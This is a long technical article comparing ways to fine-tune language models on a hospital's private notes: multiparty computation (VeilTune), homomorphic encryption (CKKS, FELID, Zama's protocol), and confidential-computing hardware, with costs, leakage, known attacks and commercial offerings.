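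The proof treats each multiplication and comparison as an ideal box that returns fresh random shares. Under this assumption, the simulated view has exactly the same distribution as the real one, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power couldn't tell them apart. The real protocol's guarantee is as strong as the subprotocols that replace the boxes.

The guarantee also assumes that the base weights are public, that both parties follow the protocol, and that the dealer colludes with neither. In practice, the dealer would be a third company that both trust. Without one, the two parties would have to create the triples together using slower cryptography.

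The published times and traffic also cover only the online phase. For SST-2, the dealer's material adds 6.8 gigabytes per step, or about a terabyte over the run. This material doesn't depend on the data, so the dealer can generate and send it in advance, but it still adds to the total computation, traffic and storage.

VeilTune also needs a lot of computing power on the customer's side. In the tests, each party had a server with an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. A hospital with that server could train the same adapter by itself in a few minutes, since RoBERTa-Large is public and small. The protocol makes sense when the provider wants an adapter trained on the hospital's notes and neither side will show the other what it has. If a hospital uses a host because it lacks hardware, VeilTune doesn't help. SecP-Tuning fits that case better, although it needs two companies that won't collude.

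### Secret weights and larger models

If the provider's base weights were secret, the hospital couldn't run the first 16 blocks in the clear, and the parties would have to run all 24 on shares. VeilTune's forward pass through eight blocks took 19.7 gigabytes per step on SST-2. Running all 24 would raise the whole step from 26 to about 65 gigabytes, not counting the triples needed to multiply secret hidden states by secret weights. Because the weights stay frozen, the parties could mask them once and reuse the masked copy, but they would need a fresh mask for every hidden state. SecP-Tuning shows that training with secret weights is possible at this scale. Its forward pass on 512-token inputs used 205 gigabytes with ordinary attention and 57 with the cosine approximation.

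RoBERTa-Large is also tiny by current standards, and it classifies text instead of writing it. The published measurements on larger models are almost all for inference. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a three-server protocol, was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters and took about five minutes per generated token. The paper also reports that most evaluations still stop at models the size of BERT, which has at most a few hundred million parameters. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model anyone had run in full under cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. The open-weight models that companies fine-tune can have a trillion parameters.

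Newer systems cut the online traffic with function secret sharing. For each comparison, the dealer gives each party a key. The parties open the masked input, and each applies its key to get a share of the answer without further messages. The keys are large, however, and work only once. Ma and colleagues measured a forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B on 64 tokens at 10.6 seconds, with 160 gigabytes of keys and other one-time material. Going from 16 tokens to 64 added about 1.6 gigabytes of this material per additional token.

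At that rate, one pass over 500 discharge notes of 500 tokens each would need about 400 terabytes of such material, which would take around 12 days to deliver over a 3-gigabit network. These figures cover only the forward passes, not gradients or Adam updates. Sharing only the last third of the model, as VeilTune does, would cut the figures by about two thirds, but the hospital would then have to run the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model itself.

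VeilTune also saves less when the model generates text. The training loss covers every token of the answer, so the last block must produce an output for each one instead of one per example. The final softmax runs over the whole vocabulary instead of a few label words. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, finding the largest score takes 31,999 comparisons, or 2.8 megabytes of communication per answer token at VeilTune's lowest rate, which is small compared with the communication the earlier layers require.

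For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and more than two hours per generated token, depending on the type of MPC protocol. The two-minute figure excludes the transfer of about 1.4 terabytes of keys per query, which would take 20 minutes over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link.

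## Homomorphic encryption: training on encrypted data

An MPC training run spends most of its time moving data between the parties. Homomorphic encryption (HE) removes nearly all of that traffic. The hospital encrypts its notes, uploads them once and can then disconnect, while the provider trains the adapter alone by doing arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. Only the hospital has the key. This suits a customer without GPUs, but the provider's computers must do far more work, and researchers have so far trained only very small models this way.

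### Encrypting a number so that it can still be added

Most of this research uses CKKS, a scheme from 2017 named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A toy version shows how it works. Let all arithmetic wrap around at 1,000, and let the hospital's secret key be 13. To encrypt a 3, the hospital does the following:

1. It multiplies the 3 by a scale of 100, to leave room for two decimal places, and gets 300.
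2. It adds a small random error, say 2, and gets 302.
3. It draws a random number, say 57, and subtracts 57 × 13 = 741. The result is −439, which wraps to 561.

The ciphertext is the pair (561, 57). To decrypt it, the hospital computes 561 + 57 × 13 = 1,302, which wraps to 302, then divides by the scale to get 3.02. CKKS leaves the small error in the answer and treats it like a rounding error.

A second ciphertext, (126, 21), encrypts 4. The provider can add the two pairs part by part and get (687, 78) without knowing the key. The hospital decrypts this as 687 + 78 × 13 = 1,701, which wraps to 701, or 7.01.

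In the real scheme, the key and each part of the pair are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. One ciphertext can then hold 32,768 numbers in positions called slots, which is known as packing, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. The hidden states of a 128-token text, at 768 numbers per token, exactly fill three ciphertexts.

With packing, a matrix multiplication has to add numbers that sit in different slots of the same ciphertext, so the provider rotates the slots to line them up. To add up (1, 2, 3, 4), it rotates a copy by two places to (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates a copy of that by one place and adds again, and every slot holds 10.

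After the provider rotates a ciphertext or multiplies two together, the hospital's secret key can no longer decrypt the result. The provider uses helper keys to convert the result back into a form that the secret key can decrypt. The hospital creates these helper keys, which are encrypted pieces of its secret key, and uploads them at the start.

### Levels and bootstrapping

When the provider multiplies two ciphertexts, it also multiplies their scales. At a scale of 100, 3 is stored as 300 and 4 as 400, and their product is 120,000, which represents 12 at a scale of 10,000. The provider has to divide by 100 to get back to the original scale, much as the parties do in fixed-point MPC. In CKKS this division also shrinks the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, which starts out hundreds of digits long. A ciphertext can therefore go through only a limited number of multiplications, and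 the ones it has left are called its *levels*.

The number of levels a computation uses depends on its longest chain of multiplications, not the total number. The provider can compute x⁸ in three levels by squaring repeatedly (x², x⁴, x⁸), while multiplying by x seven times in a row would take seven. Multiplying by a public number also uses a level, but adding and rotating don't.

To continue after the last level, the provider bootstraps the ciphertext. It runs the decryption formula inside the encryption, using an encrypted form of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same numbers with most of its levels restored. The hard part is the wrap-around, the step that turned 1,302 into 302. No polynomial jumps back at regular intervals, so the provider approximates the step with a sine wave, which repeats.

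Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, timed these operations on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, with settings that allow nine multiplications between bootstraps:

| Operation on one ciphertext | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Add another ciphertext | 0.02 |
| Multiply by public numbers | 0.1 |
| Rotate | 0.49 |
| Multiply by another ciphertext | 0.6 |
| Bootstrap | 60 |
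| Bootstrap when the numbers may be large | 137 |

A bootstrap takes as long as a hundred or more multiplications, so designers rearrange the whole computation to need fewer of them.

### Why softmax has to go

The provider can only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it can evaluate only polynomials. It can't choose between two formulas based on a number's value, because it can't see the value. It has to approximate any non-polynomial function in a language model with a polynomial.

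Raising (1 + x/2ᵏ) to the power 2ᵏ approximates the exponential function eˣ and takes k squarings. For x = −1 and k = 3, this gives 0.875⁸, or 0.344, compared with the true value of 0.368. With k = 14, the approximation is correct to four decimal places. But 14 squarings need 14 levels, so the provider has to bootstrap during the computation.

Softmax is much harder, because the provider also has to find a maximum and divide. Both operations need high-degree polynomials, and each polynomial is accurate only for inputs in a fixed range. Outside that range its value can quickly become enormous, and the provider wouldn't notice because the values are encrypted.

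Rho and colleagues therefore take softmax out of the attention layers. In ordinary attention, each token has a query vector Q and a key vector K, and softmax turns the match between token i's query and token j's key into a weight. Their replacement, a Gaussian kernel, computes the weight directly from the distance between the two vectors:

weight(i, j) = exp(−‖Qᵢ − Kⱼ‖² / (2√n))

where n is the length of the hidden state. Identical vectors get a weight of 1, and distant ones get almost 0. The formula has no maximum, and its only division is by a fixed number. The exponent is never positive, so the exponential can't blow up. For one layer's attention weights on a 128-token text, the kernel took 1.4 seconds and softmax took 9.

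However, no ordinary pretrained model uses this kind of attention, so the provider has to build or convert one. Rho and colleagues pretrained their own small model and, in the last 100 steps, penalized it for producing numbers outside the input range of the polynomial that would later process them. A provider can do this work without encryption, on public text, before any customer arrives, but it can't simply offer encrypted fine-tuning of a standard Llama model.

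### One training step under encryption

In this scheme, the hospital and the provider would carry out a training step like this:

1. The hospital turns the tokens of a discharge note into vectors with the model's embedding table, which both sides know. It encrypts the vectors and uploads them. To hide the billing codes as well, it has to encrypt those too.
2. The provider runs the encrypted hidden states through the model. It knows the base weights W, so computing hW only involves multiplying ciphertexts by known numbers. For a 128-token text this took 0.28 seconds per matrix, compared with 1.26 seconds if W had also been encrypted.
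3. It adds the adapter's contribution. The adapter's matrices A and B are encrypted, because the provider computes their updates from encrypted data. The provider calculates (hA)B, not h(AB), so it only ever multiplies ciphertexts by small encrypted matrices.
4. It computes the loss and the gradients, still under encryption. One softmax remains here, in the loss.
5. It updates A and B with a modified version of Adam.

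The last step needs the modification because Adam divides by a square root plus a tiny constant, typically 10⁻¹², and no manageable polynomial approximates that division accurately for numbers that small. Rho and colleagues moved the constant inside the square root and made it much larger, between 0.0002 and 0.4 depending on the task. VeilTune handles a similar problem by scaling up the gradients.

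LoRA makes a much bigger difference in encrypted training than in ordinary training. In full fine-tuning, every weight would become encrypted after the first update. With LoRA, the trained weights fill 15 ciphertexts instead of 368, and the optimizer takes 10 seconds per step instead of 253. In total, training on one 128-token example took 61 seconds with LoRA and the Gaussian kernel, compared with 424 seconds with full fine-tuning and softmax.

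Arithmetic on ciphertexts produces results encrypted under the same key, so the provider stores the finished adapter in a form that only the hospital can decrypt. To use the adapter, the hospital sends an encrypted note. The provider runs the model on the note and returns an encrypted answer. This takes about 27 seconds for a 128-token text.

### How well the encrypted model learned

The model in these tests had two layers, compared with 24 in RoBERTa-Large, and an adapter of rank 2. The table shows how its scores fell as Rho and colleagues changed the design to suit encryption. The scores for SST-2 (film reviews), RTE and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) are percentages of correct answers. The last row averages the scores from six tasks, which use different measures.

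| Task | Full fine-tuning, softmax | Full fine-tuning, Gaussian kernel | LoRA, Gaussian kernel | The same, trained under encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
| QNLI | 83.8 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| RTE | 58.8 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Six-task average | 70.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 66.2 |

The kernel barely lowers the score. Most of the average drop comes from the small adapter, and encrypted training lowers the score by another point and a half. The gap is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs.

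One pass over SST-2 took 130 hours on eight GPUs. VeilTune scored higher on that task after a 2.5-hour run on 32 sentences, but it starts from a much larger pretrained model and runs most of it unencrypted.

Choosing the training settings is a harder problem for a real customer. Rho and colleagues first tested learning rates and other settings on unencrypted data, and the best ones differed widely between tasks. A provider couldn't do that with the hospital's encrypted notes, and it couldn't monitor the loss during training because that is encrypted too. The hospital would have to do the trial runs itself, pay for several encrypted runs, or guess.

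### FELID and the eightfold speedup

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the Gaussian kernel and LoRA but reorganizes the arithmetic. Most of the gain comes from packing a batch of 16 examples together, with the same entry of all 16 stored side by side. Rho and colleagues encrypt each example separately, so the provider needs many rotations to add up the numbers within each one. Multiplying a batch of 16 by the base weights in one attention block takes 480 rotations in FELID, compared with 102,480 in the earlier scheme.

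FELID also combines bootstrapping with functions that act on one number at a time, such as GELU. Since the provider already computes sines and cosines when it bootstraps, it can build other functions out of them. For x between −¼ and ¼, for example, the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, is equal to

arcsin(sin 2πx) / 4π + arcsin(−cos 4πx) / 8π + 1/16

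At x = 0.1 the three terms are 0.05, −0.0125 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.1. At x = −0.1 the first term becomes −0.05 and the sum is 0. The provider computes the function during a bootstrap it needed anyway, with little extra computation. Together with shorter chains of multiplications, this cut the number of bootstraps per step from 2,300 to 919.

A training step on a batch of 16 texts of 128 tokens took 650.6 seconds on one H200, a data-centre GPU. That is one forward pass, one backward pass and one update, so a complete fine-tuning run would take many times longer. Bootstrapping still accounted for about 60% of the time. Larger batches reduced the time per example slightly, from 45 seconds in batches of 4 to 37 seconds in batches of 64.

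FELID's claimed eightfold speedup depends on which software library runs the earlier algorithms. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented those algorithms in their own library and ran them on the same H200, where a step took 5,238 seconds. The original timings imply only about 820 seconds for 16 examples on the cheaper RTX 4090, because Rho and colleagues used a proprietary library that bootstraps several times faster. FELID is about a fifth faster than those timings. The rerun is the fairer test of the algorithms, and FELID's model also does somewhat more work per layer. Encrypted training could become much quicker than either paper reports if someone moved FELID to the faster library.

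At the current speed, one epoch over the hospital's 500 notes would take almost six hours if the hospital cut each note to 128 tokens and accepted a two-layer model. The time grows in proportion to the number of layers, so 12 layers would take about 35 hours. Zhang and colleagues haven't trained a model that deep. To see whether the small CKKS errors build up, they repeated their two layers to make models of up to 12 layers and ran one encrypted step on each. The largest error was below 0.0002.

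FELID also needs less preparation than the earlier scheme. Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention in a standard two-layer BERT model and retrained the affected weights to imitate the original, which took 30 to 60 minutes. After encrypted training, the average score on three tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.754 for ordinary full fine-tuning with softmax.

### What each side learns

An honest-but-curious provider learns the number of examples the hospital sent, the training settings and the maximum text length. Every example takes up 128 positions, so the provider doesn't see individual lengths, which it would see in VeilTune. It also can't search the adapter for traces of the notes, because the adapter is encrypted.

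The hospital never receives the base weights, so this method also works with a provider's secret model. But Rho and colleagues warn that their method doesn't protect the model in the strict cryptographic sense, because a customer could still try to copy it by studying its answers.

Neither scheme lets the hospital verify that the provider did the training. The provider could skip half of the steps and return valid ciphertexts of a worse adapter.

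### Encrypting only the matrix multiplications

A customer with a small computer can eliminate most of the added computation by handling the steps that are difficult to do on encrypted data. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) describes such a protocol from Zama, a company that specializes in homomorphic encryption. For each matrix in the model, the hospital encrypts the hidden state h and sends it to the provider, which multiplies it by the public weights W and returns the encrypted hW. The hospital decrypts this, adds hAB from its own adapter, and applies softmax or any other function without encryption. Then it encrypts the result for the next matrix. The backward pass works in the same way.

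This protocol is split fine-tuning with encrypted traffic. The attacks that reconstruct notes from hidden states fail because the provider sees only ciphertexts. The provider never multiplies two ciphertexts and never bootstraps, so the protocol can handle an ordinary model, including its softmax. The tests used Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters and 16 layers.

The scheme works on whole numbers, unlike CKKS, so the hospital has to round each hidden state to 8 bits. With one fixed rounding scale for everything, the model's perplexity on maths problems after training was 33.4, compared with 1.238 for ordinary training. It was 1.239 when the hospital chose a new scale for each token and the provider used a separate scale for each channel of the weights.

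A training step on a single 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, one step on a 500-token note would take 30 hours. A data-centre GPU would be faster, and the provider could divide the tokens among many machines. But the perplexity figures come from 2,500 unencrypted training steps, which would have taken 100 days on the laptop with encryption. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only the first five steps, where the loss was nearly identical.

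They estimate that the hospital's share of the arithmetic is under 100 million operations per step, which is trivial for any laptop, although this excludes encryption and decryption. The main burden is staying connected. Each layer has seven matrices, some of which the provider can process in parallel, so a step takes roughly 130 round trips. The ciphertexts are four to five times as large as the numbers they contain, and a 16-token step moves about 100 megabytes.

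The protocol can't protect secret base weights. If the hospital encrypted a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the answer would be the first row of W. The designers therefore assume that the base model is public. They also assume that the provider is honest but curious.

| Design | Who can decrypt | Customer during training | Who gets the adapter | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
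| Rho and colleagues; FELID | The customer | Offline after the upload | The provider stores it, encrypted under the customer's key | Can stay with the provider |
| Zama's protocol | The customer | Online throughout | The customer, in the clear | Must be public |
| VeilTune (MPC) | Nobody alone; the parties open only the adapter | Online throughout | The provider, in the clear | Must be public |

PrivTuner, which Yang Li, Wenhan Yu and Jun Zhao proposed in 2024, also combines homomorphic encryption with LoRA. Rho and colleagues note that it focuses more on the energy training uses.

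### Training only a small network

Another way to reduce computation is to freeze the language model and train only a small network on its output. *PriFT* (Ma, Makri and Zisaric, 2026) uses a transformer to turn each text into a list of features, then trains the small network on the protected features. This training can use either MPC or homomorphic encryption, with standard software libraries for both, so the paper is one of the few to compare the two directly. MPC was much faster, and both came close to the accuracy of unprotected training.

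PriFT also has a "semi-private" mode, which decrypts the true and predicted labels during training. This makes the MPC version about three times as fast. In the hospital's case the true labels are the billing codes, so if the provider could see them, it would learn what each patient was treated for. The mode makes more sense when only the text is secret.

This result is consistent with those from the larger systems. MPC mainly adds network traffic, while homomorphic encryption mainly adds computation, and on a fast network the traffic is currently the smaller burden. Homomorphic encryption looks better when the customer has a slow connection or can't stay online.

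### Why the customer must not share decrypted results

In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio found an attack on CKKS that uses ciphertexts and the decrypted results of some of them. The usual definition of secure encryption doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the attacker sees only ciphertexts.

In the toy example, the provider holds the ciphertext (561, 57). If the hospital tells it that the decrypted value was exactly 302, the provider knows that 561 + 57 × key wraps to 302. The only solution is 13, which is the hospital's key, so the provider can now read everything else the hospital has uploaded. With real ciphertexts the unknowns are polynomials, but the algebra is just as simple.

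The attack works because CKKS leaves the random error in its answers. This error hides the key, and someone who sees the exact answer can subtract the error out. Schemes that round the error away before giving an answer don't have this weakness.

The standard remedy is to add fresh random noise to a decrypted result before sharing it. If the hospital reported 317 instead of 302, the provider would solve the equation and get 908, which is useless. The noise has to be much larger than the scheme's own error and grow with the number of results the hospital shares, so this protection makes the results less precise. HE-OFT, the scheme in which several organizations decrypt answers together, has a similar trade-off.

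In the schemes of Rho and FELID, the hospital decrypts answers for its own use, so the attack doesn't apply as long as the answers stay there. But the hospital could easily break this condition by accident, for example by sending the provider the decrypted loss so that the provider can decide when to stop training, or by pasting a model's raw scores into a support request. Sending only the chosen billing code reveals far less than sending exact scores.

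A malicious provider could make such a mistake much worse. It holds the helper keys, which are encrypted pieces of the hospital's secret key, and might return something built from them instead of an answer. If the hospital then shared the decrypted numbers, it would reveal part of its key.

### The problem underneath the encryption

Without such help, an attacker who wants the key has to solve the ring learning with errors problem, which HE-OFT also relies on. Cryptographers study it as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in a space with thousands of dimensions. "Ring" refers to the polynomials, which give the lattice extra symmetry. That symmetry lets one ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers, but an attacker may also be able to exploit it.

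Mathematicians have argued for years about how much confidence ring learning with errors deserves. A well-known proof shows that the problem is hard if certain problems on "ideal" lattices, a highly symmetrical kind, are hard in the worst case. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected in June that attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now rely on them as a foundation. This criticism of the proof doesn't give anyone a way to break CKKS. But without the proof, the case for the scheme's security rests on many people having tried and failed to find a good attack.

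The quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than the almost exponential time of earlier attacks. It works on some versions of ring learning with errors and on module lattices, related structured lattices that NIST, the US standards agency, uses in its new encryption standards.

The attack has no practical effect on those standards for now. The panel at CIRG calls its scale "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on problems far larger than anyone will ever face. The panel advises organizations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, use the highest security level their applications can support, and design systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography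 results*, also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports Anthropic's statement that today's security faces no real-world risk.

These judgements don't transfer automatically to homomorphic encryption, which uses very different parameters. Rho and colleagues use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and numbers of up to 1,555 bits, while Frery and colleagues use 2,048 coefficients and 39 bits. Both aim for the usual 128-bit security level, at which the best known attacks need about 2¹²⁸ operations. The panel leaves open whether improved versions of the attack will reduce the number of operations needed to break other practical systems built on structured lattices, and CKKS is one of these systems. Someone would have to calculate that number for each set of parameters.

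Unstructured lattices look safer after November. Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on them, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. But a hospital can't easily switch to them, because encrypted training is barely practical even with packing, which depends on the structure that the new attack exploits.

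## Fine-tuning inside trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a provider compute on the hospital's notes without decrypting them. Trusted hardware decrypts them, but only inside chips designed to keep the provider from reading their contents. The GPU then does ordinary arithmetic, so a standard model can train with softmax and Adam at close to normal speed. The hospital has to trust the chipmakers, and it has to trust that nobody tampers with a machine in someone else's data centre. This approach is called confidential computing, and the protected region is a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

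### How the notes reach the GPU

Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server. The company controls the hypervisor, the software that manages these machines, and can use it to read their memory. Recent server processors can shield a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, using TDX on Intel chips and SEV-SNP on AMD chips. According to *Encryption & Key Management*, product documentation from the AI company Cohere, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys it generates internally and never releases, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

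Training also needs a GPU, and NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have a confidential mode. The processor and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt all data sent between them. The GPU decrypts the data into a protected part of its memory only after its security hardware has verified the environment, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains.

The hospital still needs to know that the machine at the other end really is set up this way. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a system that checks this before it hands over any secrets. For the hospital's job, it would go roughly like this:

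1. The hospital encrypts its training file with its own key and uploads it. It also writes a policy listing the exact software it will accept.
2. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor measures the firmware, which measures the operating system in turn. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one byte of the software changes.
3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its own measurements. The signing key traces back to an identity key that NVIDIA built into the chip, so a verifier can tell a real GPU from an imitation. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
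4. The processor supplies a similar signed report on the virtual machine, and a module in the operating system hashes the training program itself.
5. A key service, which runs in its own TEE and which the hospital has already verified, compares all of this with the policy. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key to the training program.
6. The program decrypts the notes, trains the adapter, and encrypts it under the hospital's key before saving it.

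Steps 2 to 5 are attestation. As in MPC, either party could receive the final adapter, and whoever does can study it for traces of the notes.

The report also has to cover the key the hospital uses to encrypt its secrets. Otherwise a dishonest provider could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and a key belonging to another. Cohere's system generates the key inside the TEE and ties it to the report, so only the machine that passed the check can decrypt what the customer sends.

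### What a valid report leaves unchecked

Attestation identifies a program by its fingerprint, which doesn't show what the program does. If the provider's training program copied every note into a log file outside the TEE, the hardware would still sign a valid report containing that program's fingerprint, and the hospital could not tell from the report that its notes had leaked.

Someone therefore has to read the code, rebuild it from source, and confirm that the rebuilt version has the fingerprint in the report. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 2.4 million lines in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, and 615,000 in Transformers, a popular library of models. PyTorch had 18 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and vLLM, a program that serves models to many users at once, had 31 in only 146,000 lines. Shi and colleagues used one of the vLLM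 vulnerabilities to make the server reuse one user's stored data for another, and both users received a reply greeting Alice. Running the server inside a TEE would not prevent this kind of attack.

One remedy is to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. In GIFT, the large serving program handles only encrypted text, while a separate monitor holds the keys and operates the GPU. The monitor is 5,600 lines long, which an auditor could realistically read. GIFT covers only inference, and a training version would need its own rules for gradients and checkpoints.

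Administrators are another gap. Many clouds manage their machines with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary management command to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because it only protects against access from outside the virtual machine. ENCLAVEX gives the key to the attested program instead of the whole virtual machine, and disables the operating system's tools for dumping memory.

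A hospital checking a fine-tuning service would want to know at least:

- whether the training code is public, and whether outsiders can reproduce the measured version from it;
- what leaves the TEE during a run, including logs, error messages and checkpoints (an error message can easily quote the line of the training file that caused it);
- who can approve a new version of the software, and whether the hospital's key goes to that version automatically;
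- whether the check runs on the hospital's own computer.

Cohere shows customers a page with their deployment's attestation details, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes this page as informational. The check that protects the data happens in a small program on the customer's side, which sends nothing if the evidence is wrong. The program verifies the evidence itself on AMD machines, but on Intel machines, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, it relies on Intel Trust Authority, a service run by the processor's manufacturer.

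Inspecting the code is harder when the provider has secrets too. In principle, a TEE can hold both the hospital's notes and a provider's unpublished base weights, while protecting both with MPC takes enormous effort. But each side then has to approve the code, since it could leak either secret. A provider that considers its training software a trade secret could show it to an auditor both sides trust, but the hospital would then be relying on the auditor.

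### What confidential mode costs

In confidential mode, the GPU still does arithmetic at full speed. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU, so it depends heavily on the workload.

Published figures for inference vary widely. Shi and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 7%, and up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, which involves more traffic between processor and GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found losses of less than 7% for typical queries and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model, which spends more time computing for each byte it receives. Some members of this second group worked for Phala, which sells confidential GPU time.

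Schambach and colleagues measured a much higher throughput overhead for Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, at 62.8% for the smallest batch size and 35.0% for the largest. Nearly all of it came from the confidential virtual machine and GPU, since ENCLAVEX's own additions had no measurable effect. These tests used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Confidential mode's overhead is probably highest for short requests, because the processor has to launch new work on the GPU for every token the model generates.

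Fine-tuning on one GPU should have less overhead than this. The hospital's 500 notes of 500 tokens each make 250,000 token numbers, about a megabyte per epoch. The base weights cross the connection once, at the start, and the hidden states, gradients and Adam's averages can all stay on the GPU. The closest measurement in Schambach and colleagues' tests is the delay before the first word of an answer, when the model processes the whole prompt at once. The overhead on that delay fell from 38.3% for 32-token prompts to 11.2% for 1,024-token prompts. Training adds a backward pass and an update, but those also run on the GPU.

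Training on several confidential GPUs adds the overhead of protecting the messages between them. In data-parallel training, each GPU processes part of the batch, and then the GPUs average their gradients. The sending GPU must encrypt and authenticate every message, and the receiving GPU must check and decrypt it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a training iteration on four confidential GPUs took 8 times as long on average as the same iteration without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

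LoRA should avoid much of this, because the GPUs only need to exchange the adapter's much smaller gradients. Smaller gradients don't help when a model is too large for one GPU, because the GPUs then have to pass hidden states to each other on every step. NVIDIA advertises that its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between them in hardware at nearly full speed. If that holds in training, most of the slowdown Lee and colleagues reported would disappear.

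Some designs avoid confidential GPUs. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier et al., 2026) runs the model in a TEE on the processor and sends only the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The TEE adds noise r to the hidden state h, the GPU computes (h + r)W, and the TEE subtracts rW to get hW. An attacker who saw the unmasked values could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy. On models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, this design was nearly twice as fast as running everything on the processor. The tests cover only inference, but the subtraction would work equally well for gradients passing back through frozen weights.

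### What companies sell

Most confidential AI services only run finished models. Apple, Google and Meta already use such systems, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Business customers gained two prominent options in autumn 2026.

Cohere began offering an encrypted version of its Model Vault in September. Each customer gets dedicated machines, and Cohere's *Supported Models* lists small and medium-sized models from Cohere, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral, each running on one H100. The list includes customized Cohere models, so a hospital could run a tuned model in the vault, but the service covers only inference, not tuning. It was still in beta when Cohere wrote its FAQ. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to open-source the whole serving stack, so that independent auditors can check that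 it doesn't log or export data.

OpenAI's Private Inference, which protects prompts and responses while the model is running, is at an earlier stage. OpenAI introduced it at its developer conference in September and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI lists it as an alpha version and hasn't given a date for general release. It has announced nothing similar for its fine-tuning service, which it is closing.

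Phala sells confidential fine-tuning. Its *Private Training* advertises LoRA training on Intel TDX machines with H100 or H200 GPUs. Customers encrypt their datasets before upload, and several data owners can train one model together if they all approve the code. After training, customers receive a signed record that links the code, the datasets and the resulting model.

| Service | What it protects | Fine-tuning | Status |
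|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Prompts and responses | No | Beta |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Prompts and responses | No | Alpha, small pilot |
| Phala's Private Training | Training data | Yes, LoRA | On sale |

A customer with engineers can also rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, which Microsoft's cloud has offered since 2024, and run its own training program there. This is more work than uploading a file, but the hospital knows what code is running because it chose the code. This approach works only for open-weight models.

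### Trusting the chip and the building

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital's notes would stay private even if the provider published the ciphertexts, as long as the underlying mathematical problem stayed hard. A TEE holds the notes in readable form inside the provider's building, so their privacy depends on how hard it is to extract them.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists what a customer has to trust, including the processor, the GPU, the firmware of both, Intel's attestation service and Cohere's build process. Some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so outsiders cannot examine it, though attestation can show that it is genuine. Batan Arachchige and colleagues complain that NVIDIA has published few specifications for its confidential GPUs, which makes their security hard to analyse.

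Cohere also lists risks that remain even if everything works as designed. The operator can see when requests arrive and how large they are, and it can stop the machine. In a fine-tuning job, the timing and size of requests would reveal the approximate size of the dataset and the length of the run, which is similar to what VeilTune leaks. Other programs on the same processor may also learn something through side channels such as timing or shared caches, which ENCLAVEX and GIFT both leave out of their threat models. Language-model training is fairly resistant to side channels because the GPU performs nearly the same operations whatever the text says, but the software that splits notes into tokens behaves differently for different words.

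The manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw that let a malicious host interfere with programs inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD treated it as a bug and issued a fix.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 are harder to fix. All three target the connection between the processor and its memory chips, and rely on how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption depends on a secret key and the data's address, but not on when the data was written. The same value written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the connection can notice repetitions, and someone who controls it can put old data back. Intel's earlier designs for small protected regions guarded against this, but the method didn't scale to the hundreds of gigabytes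 that a server needs.

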